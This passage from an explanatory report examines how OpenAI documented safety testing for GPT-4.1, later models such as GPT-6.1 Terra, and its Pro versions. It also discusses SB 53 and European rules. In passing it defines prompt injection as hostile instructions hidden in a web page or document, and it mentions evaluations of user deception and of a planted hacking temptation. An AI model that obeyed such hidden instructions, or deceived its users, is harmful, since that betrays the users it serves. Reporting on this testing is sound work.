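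The part on severe risks is one paragraph. OpenAI continued to treat the models as High risk in biology and chemistry. Based on tests of nearly finished versions, it also said the models had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If OpenAI had run the tests on GPT-4.1, it could have published a similar sentence about that model, and readers would have known that someone had checked and what they had concluded.

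The addendum covers much less than a full card. It has no results on invented facts or on conflicts between developers and users, and no work by outside testers. The conflict tests would have been especially useful to a business that had built a product on the API. But the addendum let customers see where the new versions were worse than the ones they were using, which GPT-4.1's customers could not do on launch day.

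OpenAI published it seven weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, so the law didn't yet require it. The European duties had begun in August 2025 and may have encouraged OpenAI to keep better records. But neither the European duties nor SB 53 requires a public report on harassment or emotional reliance, so neither explains why OpenAI published results on those subjects.

More recent updates cover more topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, has chapters on training data, jailbreaks over several turns, health advice, invented facts, compliance with restrictions, and deception of users. It also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. OpenAI published no prompt injection tests when it released GPT-4.1.

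A system card can include a section on a topic but give little information about it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired its training data, even though the o3 and o4-mini system card has a passage on the subject.

### A closer comparison

GPT-6.1 Terra is a useful comparison because OpenAI sold it much as it had sold GPT-4.1. It is a fast, cheap model for developers and office work, but not the company's most capable.

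| | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-6.1 Terra (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $2 and $8 | $1 and $5 |
| Gain that OpenAI reported over an older model | 21 points over GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified | 15 points over GPT-5.6 Terra on Agents' Last Exam |
| Stronger OpenAI model | o3, two days later | GPT-6 Astra, already released |
| Safety document at launch | None | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |

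The prices for Terra come from InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026). Agents' Last Exam is a test of professional tasks on a computer, such as turning architectural drawings into a 3D model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* claimed that at medium effort the model matched GPT-6 Astra on this test at a tenth of the price per token.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers most of the subjects in the Sol and Luna update and adds a chapter on whether Terra avoids a planted temptation while working on difficult hacking problems. OpenAI tested Terra, the cheaper model, separately and attached the results to a stronger model's card, which is roughly what critics had wanted it to do for GPT-4.1.

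But Terra is much more dangerous than GPT-4.1 was. According to InfoCity, it reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI gave it the same strict safeguards as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own rules would have called for tests and probably a public account of the results. GPT-5.1 is only a partly better precedent, because OpenAI treated it as High risk in biology and chemistry, while GPT-4.1 very probably fell below every such threshold. The recent addenda make it likely, but not certain, that OpenAI would now document a model like GPT-4.1.

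OpenAI still writes full system cards for its largest releases. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, includes a chapter on how the company uses the models internally, separate tests for the High and Critical levels, and an analysis of how attackers might misuse the models.

California's SB 53 also appears to affect what goes into these documents. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant links to a list of supported languages, the company's usage policies and its help pages. These correspond closely to the basic facts that the law requires, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to include them.

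### Products without a card of their own

Since GPT-4.1, OpenAI has released some models without their own system cards. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March 2026 with no system card. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers a related product released the same day. The post argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, including biological research and planning cyberattacks, and that, as far as its authors knew, OpenAI had released it without any safety tests. They made the same complaint about GPT-5.2 Pro, and later added that the problem went back at least to o3-pro.

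The claim about missing cards is stronger than the claim about missing tests, because outsiders can see what a company publishes but not which tests it runs. OpenAI also has a reasonable explanation. Its later GPT-5.5 card describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses more parallel computing while it works on an answer. OpenAI generally treats the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately when it thinks the setting could materially change the risks.

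This is sensible for many tests. A model that refuses to write hateful material, for example, will probably still refuse when it works in parallel. It is less convincing for tests of what a model can do, because people pay for Pro to solve harder problems. OpenAI seems to agree, since it tests Pro separately in some cases.

SB 53 may not require a separate report for the Pro versions either. The law defines a frontier model by its training, and a setting that only adds computing power when the model is used involves no new training. OpenAI could argue that a Pro version is neither a new model nor a substantially modified one, and that the ordinary model's report covers it. That would be a different reason from the one for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI left without a card because it was weaker than the frontier. The Pro versions were OpenAI's strongest products of their generation and still had no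 card.
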